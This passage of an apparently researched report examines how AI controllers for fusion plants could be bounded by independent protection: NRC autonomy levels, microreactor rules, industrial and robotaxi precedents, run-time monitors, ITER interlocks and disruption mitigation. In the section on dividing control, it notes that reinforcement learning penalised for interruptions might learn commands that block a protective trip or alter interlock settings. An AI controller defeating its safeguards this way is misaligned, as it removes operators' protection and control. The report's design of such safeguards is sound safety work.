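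The automatic trip itself has also failed. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, two circuit breakers were wired in series so that opening either one would release the control rods, but neither opened when the automatic signal arrived. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. Investigators found that the same failure had happened three days earlier without the staff realising it. Poor maintenance of the same component in both breakers caused the failure, making it a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required plants to install additional equipment that did not depend on the trip system.

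An automatic trip is a long way from autonomy in the regulator's vocabulary. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023 as NUREG-2261, treats a trip as automation because it follows rules that people set in advance. In an autonomous system, by the plan's definition, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. The plan then sorts possible uses of AI into five levels:

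| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, insight | Helps with optimisation or guidance that does not affect plant safety or control | Decide |
| 2, collaboration | Recommends actions that could affect safety or control | Check and carry out each one |
| 3, operation | Decides and acts | Supervise |
| 4, fully autonomous | Decides, acts and adapts | Nothing the system relies on |

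The NRC expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny. The DIII-D experiments do not fit the scale neatly. PACMAN's tearing-mode system acts when a trained network's risk estimate crosses a threshold that engineers chose, so it is partly autonomous and partly automatic. Level 3 is also difficult to apply to fast control, because a person can supervise a power change that takes a minute but not a coil command that takes effect in a millisecond. For the fastest commands, an assessor should treat a claim of Level 3 as Level 4 unless an independent system supervises them.

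The levels are descriptive, and the NRC is still working out what to require at each one. The NRC reports that it finished assessing gaps in its rules on AI in October 2024 and issued a new AI strategic plan in September 2025. Nuclear Engineering International describes a gap in the guidance for keeping control rooms habitable, which might need to focus on protecting equipment if no people are there. Another gap concerns periodic testing and monitoring. In September 2026 the NRC was still discussing regulatory and technical considerations at a public workshop.

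### Microreactors without operators on site

Remote operation of very small reactors has advanced further, though only in proposed rules. In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to create a process for licensing microreactors in large numbers. A year later the agency published a proposed rule, Part 57, which would allow applicants to include features for off-site or autonomous operation, according to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) would require applicants to describe those features in the application.

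The entry conditions are mostly about the reactor, with little about its controller. Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy (2026) explained to the NRC's advisory committee in *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* that a design would have to keep the radiation dose outside the site to 1 rem (10 millisieverts, roughly three years of natural background) across a broad range of accidents. It could contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, compared with roughly 70 to 150 tonnes in the large American reactors that the NRC examined. The reactor would also need control devices that shut it down rapidly, a natural tendency to lose power as it heats up, and highly reliable passive removal of the heat that remains after shutdown.

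Staffing requirements then depend on the accident analysis. Under the proposal, a plant is operator-independent if it stays under the dose limit without any operator action. Its owner could train and designate operators under a general licence and send the NRC their names each year. Otherwise, the plant is operator-dependent, and each operator would need a medical examination, an NRC-approved test and an individual licence. Even an operator-independent plant would need licensed people to manipulate the reactor controls. Power Magazine reports that one operator might be able to oversee a whole fleet.

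This is a sound way to allocate effort, because a developer who can show that the public stays safe whatever the controller does has to prove much less about the controller. However, a dose limit does not protect the machine, so a fusion plant could pass such a test and still wreck its vessel.

Part 57 remains a proposal. The NRC invited views on remote and autonomous operation, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, and the comment period closed on 15 June 2026. The executive order set a deadline of 23 November for the final rule, which does not appear to have come out by early December. The NRC did announce in March that it had finalised Part 53, a broader framework for advanced reactors. The hardware is also at an early stage. Radiant is developing a 1-megawatt transportable reactor named Kaleidos, and The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues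 Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reported in late November that the NRC had not yet licensed the company's fuel facility in Tennessee. No commercial power reactor has a record of unattended operation that a fusion developer could cite.

A rule the NRC finalised in October 2026 may be a more immediately useful model. It lets developers reuse results from federal demonstration reactors in commercial applications. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* explains that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Commonwealth Fusion Systems would face the same task if it used SPARC data to justify a controller on ARC.

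### A distillation column under AI control

The chemical plant is the only precedent here in which reinforcement learning, the method behind several of the tokamak controllers, has run industrial equipment for months. At a plant of the Japanese company JSR, conventional feedback could not fully control a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point, so staff adjusted the control valves by judgement. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that developed the AI, announced that the AI had taken over this work for 35 consecutive days. The test ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*.

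The AI ran alongside Yokogawa's conventional automation. In such a plant, separate alarms and emergency shutdown equipment stay in service whichever controller is adjusting the valves. Operators can also make the column safe easily by cutting the heat and the feed, after which it cools and settles. Because people had been running the process by hand, they could also resume manual control.

ENEOS Materials, the plant's owner and formerly JSR's elastomers business, officially adopted the AI in March 2023, after it had controlled the column for almost a year (Yokogawa, 2023). The adoption was an agreement between supplier and customer. A Japanese government programme for advanced industrial safety had subsidised the first test, but the subsidy did not amount to approval of the controller.

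The column has apparently run without an accident, although the public accounts come from the companies involved. If the first 840 hours contained no control failure, they support a claim of less than one failure per 280 hours. A full year of continuous running without one would support a claim of less than one per 2,900 hours or so. This is decent evidence for a controller that people can replace without hurry, but it would be weak evidence for one whose failure damages the plant within milliseconds. Even so, 840 hours is about a million times longer than the longest stated run of direct AI control on a tokamak.

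### Driverless cars

Among learned systems, robotaxis have the largest record of working without a person at the controls. Waymo reported 100 million miles without a driver by July 2025, which is nearly 7 million hours at an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, though spread across many software versions. California grants separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public service. Waymo and the lorry developer Aurora have published the frameworks for their safety cases, mostly by choice.

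A driverless car usually reaches a safe state by stopping, preferably at the roadside. In October 2023 that manoeuvre harmed a pedestrian in San Francisco. A car with a human driver had struck her and thrown her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

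Stopping caused a different problem in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco and Waymo cars blocked junctions. The company said that its cars could handle dark signals but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that the outage produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly. Any plan for one operator to oversee several reactors or fusion plants has to allow for a similar surge in requests, because a grid disturbance would reach all of them at once.

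### Applying the test to fusion

A tokamak does well on the first half of the test when the concern is public safety. The vessel holds only a small amount of fuel at any moment, and almost any disturbance puts the plasma out, so the fusion reaction stops without intervention. Tritium, the heat of radioactive structures and the energy stored in the magnets remain, but designers can try to contain them passively, as Part 57 would require for a microreactor. A tokamak does much worse when the concern is damage to the machine. Without control, its plasma often ends in a disruption, and ending it gently requires working control throughout the ramp-down. A stellarator is closer to the metro because it has no large plasma current.

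No fusion plant can yet pass the second half. For example, supporting a claim of less than one loss of control per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours without a loss, or nearly three and a half years of uninterrupted flat-top. In three-second runs like the one on DIII-D, that would take 36 million pulses. A developer will therefore have to claim only modest reliability for the AI controller and rely mostly on simpler protective equipment, which engineers can test thousands of times without a plasma.

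| Precedent | Route to a safe state | Operating record | What carries over to fusion | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Brakes apply when power or air fails; seconds | Decades, on many lines | Listing every duty of the absent operator and replacing it | Stopping as a harmless default |
| Automatic landing | None near the ground; the system must finish the landing | Since 1965, with pilots aboard | Surviving a fault; an alert point after which the controller must finish | Simulators as trustworthy as those for aircraft |
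| Fission trip | Rods fall in seconds; cooling must continue | Decades, across hundreds of reactors | Simple protection, separate from normal control | A fast stop that leaves the machine unharmed |
| Microreactor proposal | Rapid shutdown, passive cooling | No commercial record of unattended running | Staffing based on what happens if nobody acts | A dose limit as protection for the machine |
| AI-run distillation column | Cut heat and feed; people can take over | 840 hours, then almost a year | Longer trials in stages, with existing protection kept | Time for a person to take over fast control |
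| Driverless car | Stop, preferably at the roadside | Over 100 million miles at one company | Permits that a regulator can suspend; testing the stopping manoeuvre itself | Learning from a large fleet on public roads |

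## Dividing control between the AI and independent protection systems

A plant needs simpler systems that can prevent its AI controller's mistakes from causing damage, and each must be able to act independently of the AI. A tokamak plant would need five layers.

| Layer | What it may sense | What it may command |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller | All control measurements, and the status of every other layer | Requests for heating, fuelling and coil currents |
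| Limits on the AI's commands | The requests and the state of the actuators | Pass, trim or reject a request |
| Monitor and fallback controller | Plasma position, current, density and heating, preferably with some sensors of its own | Take the actuators from the AI, then hold the plasma or ramp it down |
| Interlock system | Its own sensors on magnets, power supplies, cooling, heating and plasma | Cut heating, discharge coils, trigger disruption mitigation |
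| Safety system | Its own sensors for radiation, tritium, pressure and access | Isolate tritium, cut power, keep people out |

Information may flow up this table to the AI. If the interlock system reports a failing cooling pump, for example, the AI can reduce the heating before the interlock has to cut it. The AI may send commands down to the coils, heating and fuelling, but it must never be able to change the settings of the monitor, the interlock system or the safety system. If it could raise the interlock's limit on plasma current, one wrong output could both push the current too high and remove the protection against it. This is a practical concern with reinforcement learning, because training that penalises interruptions would favour any available command that prevents a trip. The AI can safely be allowed to send these systems a request to stop, provided that it cannot withdraw the request.

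### Limits on the AI's commands

PACMAN is an example of such limits in working software. It first checks whether the reconstruction of the magnetic field converged, the temperatures are above zero, and the latest reading is recent enough. If an essential input fails its check or two controllers conflict, PACMAN withholds the affected command. It also informs the operators of any conflict.

The last step clamps each remaining command between a minimum and a maximum. According to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, the clamps cover gas valves, beam and microwave power, mirror angles and the coils that make fine adjustments to the magnetic field. Many of the same limits exist lower in DIII-D's control system, and the team repeats them as a precaution. The Alfvén eigenmode controller also has a limit on how fast it may change beam power.

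These rules are sensible for an experiment, but a power plant would need more. Clamping each command separately cannot prevent harmful combinations. Beam power and plasma density may each be within limits, yet at low density part of a neutral beam passes through the plasma and heats the opposite wall, so the limit on beam power should depend on the measured density. PACMAN's clamps also run in the same program as its models, so one software fault could disable both. ITER's *Plant Control Design Handbook* requires each plant system to have built-in absolute limits that protect it from control errors, and time-critical devices to have time-outs in case central control fails.

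### Switching to the fallback controller in time

A command can respect every limit and still be wrong for the plasma at that moment. Engineers handle this with run-time assurance, which checks a controller while it operates and replaces it when necessary. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. It began as a way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it runs, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

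Simplex has three parts. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) calls them a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller and a decision module. In a fusion plant, they would be the AI controller, the fallback controller and the monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers do not need equivalent functions. A fallback whose only function is to lower the plasma current safely may therefore be enough.

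*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) states the timing rule with two regions. When the system leaves the region approved for the main controller, the backup must start before the system leaves the larger safe region. For a plasma, the monitor also has to allow for delays and for what the fallback can physically achieve. The AI may keep control until the monitor's next check only if

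*Reach*(*x*, *δ*) ⊆ *F*.

- *x* is the plasma's present state, such as its position, current, density and temperature, with an allowance for measurement error.
- *δ* is the time until the fallback's commands would take effect if the monitor waited until its next check to switch. It includes the delays of the sensors, the computer and the actuators.
- *Reach*(*x*, *δ*) is the set of all states the plasma could pass through in that time, given any command the limits allow the AI to send and any disturbance the design has to withstand.
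- *F* is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still bring the plasma to a safe state without damage.
- The symbol ⊆ means that the first set lies entirely inside the second.

If a check finds that the condition no longer holds, the monitor must switch at once. The previous check already established that a switch at this moment will be in time. Tight limits on the AI's commands help because they shrink the set of states the plasma could reach.

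The longer the delay, the smaller the vertical drift at which the monitor must switch to the fallback. Suppose, for illustration, that the fallback can recover a plasma up to 40 millimetres from its intended height, and that an uncorrected drift grows 2.7-fold every 5 milliseconds. The monitor must then switch at about 15 millimetres if the delay is 5 milliseconds, about 5 millimetres if it is 10 milliseconds, and less than 1 millimetre if it is 20 milliseconds. Ordinary height errors on EXL-50U were 1 to 5 millimetres, so a monitor with the 20-millisecond delay would repeatedly remove the AI unnecessarily. A wrong AI command could also speed up the drift and lower these thresholds further.

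The monitor can calculate the reachable states during operation, but only if it finishes within its time limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this method, called real-time reachability. For a full plasma model, engineers would probably have to do most of the calculations before the pulse and give the monitor a simpler boundary to check.

Establishing *F* is harder. The DIII-D team wants learned controllers partly because they can reach conditions in which traditional controllers fail. The fallback has to bring a plasma out of those conditions, though it does not have to hold one there. The published handovers offer little evidence that it could. On EXL-50U, for instance, the conventional controller took over at the end of a preset window, whereas a plant's fallback would take over when something had gone wrong.

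A single fallback controller may not be enough. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* calculates fallback controllers for different sampling rates and a rule for choosing between them. Its method applies to linear systems, and a plasma is approximately linear only near a chosen operating point. A tokamak might therefore need separate fallbacks for the current rise, flat-top and ramp-down, each with its own set of states from which it can recover the plasma.

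### Interface contracts between modules

A monitor can enforce a controller's operating domain only if someone has written that domain down. *Robustness by Design* (Glukhov, Subbotin and Nurgaliev, 2025) proposes explicit contracts between the physics-based, data-driven and rule-of-thumb modules of a control system. Each contract would define where a module applies, who or what is accountable for its output, and what happens when it cannot be used. The paper's example is a trained module that identifies the plasma's confinement state, meaning how well the plasma is holding its heat.

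For PACMAN's tearing-mode model, an illustrative contract might contain these terms:

- **Domain:** plasma current, pressure and shape within the ranges of the training pulses, and profiles less than 40 milliseconds old.
- **Output:** the chance of a tearing mode in the next 200 milliseconds, recalculated every 10.
- **Accountability:** a named team checks the accuracy of the estimate and repeats the check after any change to a sensor.
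- **Fallback:** outside the domain the model returns "no estimate", and the microwave mirrors go to a preset aim.

In Subbotin's own DIII-D experiment, a contract that listed heating power would have exposed the mismatch between the unheated plasmas used in training and the heated plasma in the actual pulse before the pulse began. It would not have helped if nobody had thought to list heating, so contracts cannot replace protection that works whatever the cause of the error.

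### ITER's three separate systems

ITER has the most thoroughly documented separation of control and protection in fusion. It issued version 7 of its control handbook in 2013, republished it in 2020 and updated it in 2023, according to the project's page *CODAC Plant Control Design Handbook*. In the talk *ITER*, Grillot (2025) still describes three segregated systems, one each for conventional control, interlocks and safety. Each system has a central part, which coordinates the plant, and local parts attached to individual equipment.

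Dedicated networks connect each system. In the 2020 edition of the handbook, the safety system sends its status to the interlock and control systems, and the interlock system sends its status to the control system. Grillot divides the safety system in two. The nuclear part has 300 functions and more than 40,000 signals, and needs a licence from the French nuclear safety authority. The other part protects staff from hazards other than radiation.

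The handbook's interlock rules are detailed enough for another developer to borrow:

- Equipment that serves functions of different importance must meet the requirements of the most important one, or the designer must isolate the critical part physically and electrically.
- Wrong information must not pass from a less critical function to a more critical one.
- Duplicate protection lines must be in different areas, or have protection against a shared fire, flood or mechanical shock. Their power and cooling need matching duplication.
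- No single incident may disable several duplicate lines.
- Designers must keep complexity to the minimum required.

If a magnetic sensor supplies both the AI and the interlock system, these rules would require engineers to treat the sensor as interlock equipment and give the AI an isolated copy of its signal. The rule on complexity is also a strong argument against putting a neural network inside the interlock system.

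ITER chooses the hardware for each protection function according to how quickly it must act. *Advancing the ITER interlock system* (Brans, 2020) explains that industrial logic controllers handle functions that can take between 100 milliseconds and 1 second. These controllers are installed in pairs and fail into a known safe state. Faster functions run on chips whose circuits engineers configure directly, and hardwired loops coordinate the fast discharge of the superconducting magnets. The toroidal field coils store 41 gigajoules, and ITER ranks removing that energy when a coil stops superconducting as its most important protection function. This protection has to work whether an AI or a conventional system controls the plasma.

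Stopping a pulse instantly puts heavy loads on the machine, so ITER's interlock system first gives the control system time to end the pulse gently. Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection*, describe how:

1. A fault produces one of 42 stop codes, and a table gives that code a deadline for each of up to 32 protective actions.
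2. A counter for each action starts to run down. Meanwhile the control system receives the stop code and tries to end the pulse.
3. A further fault can shorten the time left but never lengthen it. If a counter stands at 40 seconds, a new 10-second deadline cuts it to 10, while a new 50-second deadline has no effect.
4. If a counter reaches zero, the interlock system requests the action, such as switching off the heating, discharging coils or triggering disruption mitigation.

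The same arrangement would suit an AI controller. The AI could conduct the ramp-down, and the interlock system would need only the fault signals and a clock, without having to judge the AI's commands. Two linked units in separate server rooms run the interlock logic every 100 microseconds. They also check for a heartbeat, a regular signal that the plasma control software is still running. A missing heartbeat can reveal a crash, but an AI can keep sending the signal while it sends harmful commands.

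One route does lead from the control side into ITER's interlock system, because staff have to coordinate the table of deadlines with the schedule for each pulse. In the abstract of the same talk, Garcia, Barrera and colleagues (2026) call this the first IEC 61508-compliant transfer of critical settings from the pulse schedule to the interlock layer. IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic protection systems. The route would be a weak point if an AI prepared the schedule, since its output might lengthen a deadline. A plant should either prevent the AI from affecting the table or require an independent check of every change. The handbook also allows staff to bypass interlocks under written, approved procedures, and the AI should have no part in these bypasses.

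ITER has not yet put this system into operation. Karkinsky and colleagues have tested a prototype on a platform that imitates the plant as closely as possible, and they still plan extensive checks of how well the system tolerates faults. The system needs to be ready by the time ITER's control system first tries to operate the magnets.

### Integrity levels and standards for AI

IEC 61508 assigns each protective function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most demanding. *Verification and Validation of ITER Interlock System Fast Architecture* (García Siguero, 2022) reports that ITER applies the standard to all the control functions that protect the machine. The standard measures a function in one of two ways, depending on how often the plant needs it.

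| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing on a demand | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

ITER (2016) set a target for its fast interlocks of fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in about 1,100 years of continuous service, with a response within 1 millisecond. It also allowed a 0.4% chance of any failure in 16 hours. That is an hourly rate about 2,500 times the limit for dangerous failures, so nearly all the permitted failures would have to be harmless to the machine, such as unnecessary stops.

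These rates cover random hardware failures. The standard deals with design and software errors through rules on how engineers specify, write and test the system. A trained model's failures fit poorly into either group, because the model can fail on a plasma unlike its training data even when the hardware is sound and the code is correct. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Hume, 2024), a talk by an engineer at the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), treats failures related to uncertainty as a third type and recommends supervisory functions and indicators of the model's confidence.

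Hume also advises against combining an advanced technology class with an advanced usage level. Technology class describes how far engineers can develop and review an AI under existing safety standards. Usage level describes how much responsibility the AI has, from performing the protective function itself to affecting safety only indirectly, for instance by changing how often the protection system has to act. A neural network that steers the plasma affects safety indirectly if independent layers protect the machine. If a network alone decided when to trigger disruption mitigation, it would combine hard-to-verify technology with a primary protective role. This is one engineer's advice and has no regulatory force, but it is a sound rule for the first plants.

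The two scales come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469. It covers AI inside a protective function, conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design protective functions. The second is the closest match to the five layers. Hume points out that TR 5469 gives terminology and considerations but no rules for achieving an integrity level, so a developer cannot claim one by citing the report.

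Its successor, TS 22440, should be more useful. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The series was still in preparation in 2026. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April.

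### When two layers fail together

Suppose an illustrative plant has 30 demands a year and aims for no more than 0.1 damaging events a year. The fallback controller, with its monitor, fails on 1 demand in 20. The interlock system also fails 1 time in 20 when it has to step in. If the two fail independently, the expected number of damaging events is

30 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.075 a year,

which meets the target. Now suppose that 10% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a wrong reading from a shared sensor. Engineers call this share *β*. With *p* as each layer's chance of failure, the figure becomes

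30 × [*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²] = 30 × [0.005 + 0.002025] ≈ 0.21 a year,

which is more than twice the target. The shared failures alone contribute 0.15, so adding a third layer with the same weakness could not bring the plant within the target. The designer could improve both layers to 1 failure in 40, which gives about 0.09 a year if *β* stays at 10%. Alternatively, the designer could keep them at 1 in 20 and cut the shared portion to less than 2%.

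The protection layers in a tokamak could fail together for many reasons. The few magnetic sensors sit behind the same blanket, and the controllers may use the same clock, power supply or calibration. The coils are a particular problem because the AI and the fallback controller must use the same ones, so the interlock system needs other ways to act. The plasma can also link failures across layers, because the interlock system has to act only when the fallback has already failed, and those cases are likely to be the most difficult. An average of 1 failure in 20 across all tests could therefore understate how often the interlock system fails when it is needed.

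A failure probability of 1 in 20 falls within integrity level 1 of IEC 61508 only for functions that a plant needs at most once a year. This plant needs its fallback 30 times a year, so the standard would rate the fallback by failures per hour. Failing on 1 demand in 20 means 1.5 failures a year, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 17 times the highest rate that level 1 allows.

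## Designing a shutdown that does not damage the machine

Equipment is fail-safe if it settles into a harmless condition when it loses power or commands, as a train does when its brakes come on. A tokamak at full current has no such condition. If the coils lose power, the field that positions the plasma decays and the plasma drifts into the wall. If the coils keep following the last command, a height error of 1 millimetre grows to about 55 millimetres within 20 milliseconds at the illustrative growth rate used earlier, 2.7-fold every 5 milliseconds. Switching off the heating makes the plasma's pressure fall suddenly, and the coils have to compensate. The warning about inaction in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* applies to all these cases.

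Removing the plasma current gently is harder than stopping the fusion reaction. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) judge a shutdown mainly by how much current remains when the plasma ends, because more current means larger forces on the structure and greater danger from very fast electrons.

### Five ways to stop

| Method | Time needed | Load on the machine | Faults it suits |
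|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ramp-down | Roughly 10 seconds on SPARC, a minute or more on ITER | Lowest, if control holds | Planned stops, slow faults |
| Fast ramp-down | A few seconds on SPARC | Low if it works, but closer to instability | Loss of a spare sensor or supply, a developing instability |
| Stopping fuel and heating | Heating stops in milliseconds; fusion fades over seconds | Low at first, but the current remains | Overheating, excess power, rising density |
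| Injecting pellets or gas | Tens of milliseconds, then 50–150 more on ITER for the current to die | High, but spread out | A disruption that nothing else can prevent |
| Discharging the magnets | About 25 seconds on ITER | Heats the coils and induces currents in the vessel | A coil that stops superconducting |

The SPARC figures come from simulations in which Wang, So and colleagues lowered the current from 8.7 megaamperes to below 2, a level at which existing machines have operated safely. They let the current fall by 0.5 to 3 megaamperes a second, so the descent takes about 2 to 13 seconds.

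A faster ramp-down is riskier because density usually falls more slowly than current. Operators watch the Greenwald fraction,

*f* = *n* π *a*² / *I*,

where *n* is the average density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, *a* is half the plasma's width in metres and *I* is its current in megaamperes. A disruption becomes likely as *f* approaches 1. If a plasma at *f* = 0.8 loses a quarter of its current before its density falls, *f* rises to 1.07. Shrinking the plasma lowers *f* again, but doing so too quickly can set off other instabilities. JET's experience shows how much this matters. In a recent high-performance campaign, most disruptions came while the operators were ending the pulse, according to Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*. In one type of plasma, raising the current from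 3 to 3.5 megaamperes increased the share of pulses that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

Stopping the fuel and heating is useful mainly as part of a ramp-down. Particles already in the plasma take time to leave, and a burning plasma supplies much of its own heat, so fusion continues for a few seconds. Closing a gas valve can still prevent a disruption caused by excess density. A predictor on the Chinese tokamak J-TEXT does this, with an average warning of about 40 milliseconds.

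Discharging the magnets protects the coils but not the plasma. ITER's toroidal field coils discharge their energy into resistors, and their current falls with a time constant of about 11 seconds. Because the stored energy is proportional to the square of the current, 99% of it is gone after about 25 seconds. The plasma cannot survive that loss of field, so the control system should end the pulse before discharging the magnets if the failing coil allows enough time.

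### Pellets, gas and runaway electrons

A disruption usually has two stages. The plasma loses its heat within milliseconds, and then its current dies away. Mitigation makes both stages less harmful by injecting material, usually several times as much as the plasma contains, according to *Evolution of SPI-induced disruptions in ASDEX Upgrade* (2026). One method injects gas through a fast valve. Shattered pellet injection, ITER's chosen method, fires a frozen pellet against a bend in a tube, breaking it into fragments that penetrate deeper into the plasma than gas does. Neon in the pellet turns the plasma's heat into light, which spreads over the whole wall.

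*Modelling of shattered pellet injection experiments on the ASDEX Upgrade tokamak* (2025) reports that ITER's disruption mitigation must cut heat loads by at least 90% and forces on the vessel by a factor of two to three at the machine's highest current and energy. Even a successful injection would leave a third to a half of the force. Wang, So and colleagues regard mitigation as a last resort for this reason, although they cite an estimate that an unmitigated disruption could stop a plant like ARC for months or longer.

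The plasma current must also decay at the right speed. For ITER's full current of 15 megaamperes, Votta, Artola and colleagues (2026) give a window of 50 to 150 milliseconds in *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models*. A faster decay induces large currents in the surrounding metal, and a slower one gives the plasma time to drift into the wall and drive current through it. Both put heavy forces on the structure.

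Cooling the plasma quickly can also create runaway electrons. A cold plasma conducts poorly, so the collapsing magnetic field produces a strong voltage around the ring. Collisions slow fast electrons less than slow ones, so above a certain speed the voltage accelerates electrons more than collisions slow them. These runaway electrons approach the speed of light and knock others above the threshold speed, so their number grows like an avalanche. If they strike the wall as a beam, they can melt a small area deeply. Votta and colleagues give ITER's tolerable runaway current as 150 kiloamperes, or 1% of the plasma current, though the true limit depends on how widely the beam spreads when it hits.

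Experimenters on ASDEX Upgrade, a mid-sized German tokamak, saw no runaway electrons after injecting neon or mixed deuterium-neon pellets (Halldestam, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024, *Reduced kinetic modelling of shattered pellet injection in ASDEX Upgrade*). This gives little assurance for a power plant, because the avalanche multiplies runaway electrons far more strongly at high current, and tritium decay and gamma rays from the radioactive wall keep supplying electrons to start it in a deuterium-tritium plasma. In the ITER simulations by Votta and colleagues, avoiding a beam of several megaamperes required an initial runaway current comparable to that of a single electron, along with plenty of deuterium and little neon. Protecting the wall from heat, however, requires more neon. Low-neon or staggered injections met the conditions in a hydrogen plasma, but deuterium-tritium plasmas typically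 violated them. The team found one deuterium-tritium case with a theoretically viable route to a tolerable runaway current. Until an experiment confirms it, a safety case for a large tokamak should not assume that every successful injection stops the plasma harmlessly.

### Coolant leaks and decay heat

Some faults require stopping fusion power to protect people, even if that damages the machine. If water leaks into the vessel, it puts the plasma out by itself, probably in a disruption. But if a cooling pipe breaks outside the vessel, the plasma keeps heating a wall that has lost its cooling. If the wall then fails, tritium and radioactive dust from the vessel can reach the broken pipe. ITER's design therefore includes a fusion power shutdown system, which injects impurity gas into the plasma after instruments detect the loss of coolant. The gas would probably cause a disruption, so the design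 has to allow for disruption loads on the vessel and its cooling pipes during the accident. An AI controller could start a gentler ramp-down in the meantime, but it should not be able to delay the gas.

None of these stops removes the heat that radioactive materials in the structure continue to produce. Immediately after shutdown, this decay heat is typically around 1–3% of fusion power, a smaller share than in a fission reactor. For a plant the size of ARC, that would be roughly 11 to 33 megawatts. It falls quickly at first because two of the main sources, manganese-56 in steel and tungsten-187, have half-lives of 2.6 hours and about a day. The plant is in a safe state only if cooling continues through that period without a controller, preferably by natural circulation.

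### Learned ramp-downs on TCV

The gentlest stop is also the hardest to carry out, so Wang, Pau and colleagues used machine learning to plan better ramp-downs on TCV. Their model combines simple equations for the plasma's energy and particle content with neural networks for the parts that physics describes poorly. They trained it on 311 past pulses, only five of them in the high-performance range that mattered. The model simulates about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on one graphics processor, so a reinforcement-learning program could test its plans against many variations in the plasma's starting state and behaviour.

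The program set how the current, the plasma's size and vertical stretch, and the beam power should change over time. Its goal was to reach 40 kiloamperes and 0.5 kilojoules of stored energy quickly while staying within limits on density, pressure, vertical stability and the twist of the magnetic field. Staff then entered the finished schedule into TCV's control system by hand, so the AI issued no commands during the pulse.

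With the existing schedule, two pulses that started from 140 kiloamperes had disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes, with about 4 kilojoules still in the plasma. The team then ran nine pulses with the new method:

- The first reached the target current and energy before disrupting, but exposed a fault in older control software.
- Two more went on finding and fixing that fault.
- The fourth ended in a vertical displacement. A small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall had made the plasma about ten times more unstable. The team added such errors to the training simulations.
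- The last five all ended at low current and energy. The final four, two from 140 kiloamperes and two from 170, finished below the 40-kiloampere target.

The 170-kiloampere pulses were the hardest test because the team had no ramp-down data for that plasma. In one of them, a beam lost power and a tearing mode appeared, but the plasma came down without disrupting. The sample is small. The fall in stored energy at the end was statistically significant, but the fall in current was significant only when the team left out the two debugging pulses. SPARC is meant to carry about 50 times as much current, and errors there will have more serious consequences.

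The most transferable result may be the way the schedules are prepared. Wang and colleagues could retrain the model and replan within ten hours, and they suggest that a human expert with the same fast simulator might find similar schedules. In the earlier SPARC study, Wang and colleagues propose storing a library of schedules for different plasma conditions, which engineers can check in more detailed simulators before the pulse. In simulation, their trained controller kept most quantities within limits but slightly exceeded one and had trouble with the strictest cap on the rate of energy loss. Checking a fixed schedule would reveal such violations in advance. A library would suit the fallback controller well, provided it includes schedules for a plasma that has already lost a beam or a coil supply.

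### How well predictors work

A disruption predictor estimates from live measurements whether a disruption is coming. Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, compared several predictor designs on data from DIII-D, EAST and Alcator C-Mod, a compact American tokamak that closed in 2016. They trained a separate predictor for each machine. An alarm counted only if it came at least 40 milliseconds before the disruption, the time they allowed for ITER's mitigation system. They set the alarm thresholds in advance, aiming for false alarms in about 1% of normal pulses.

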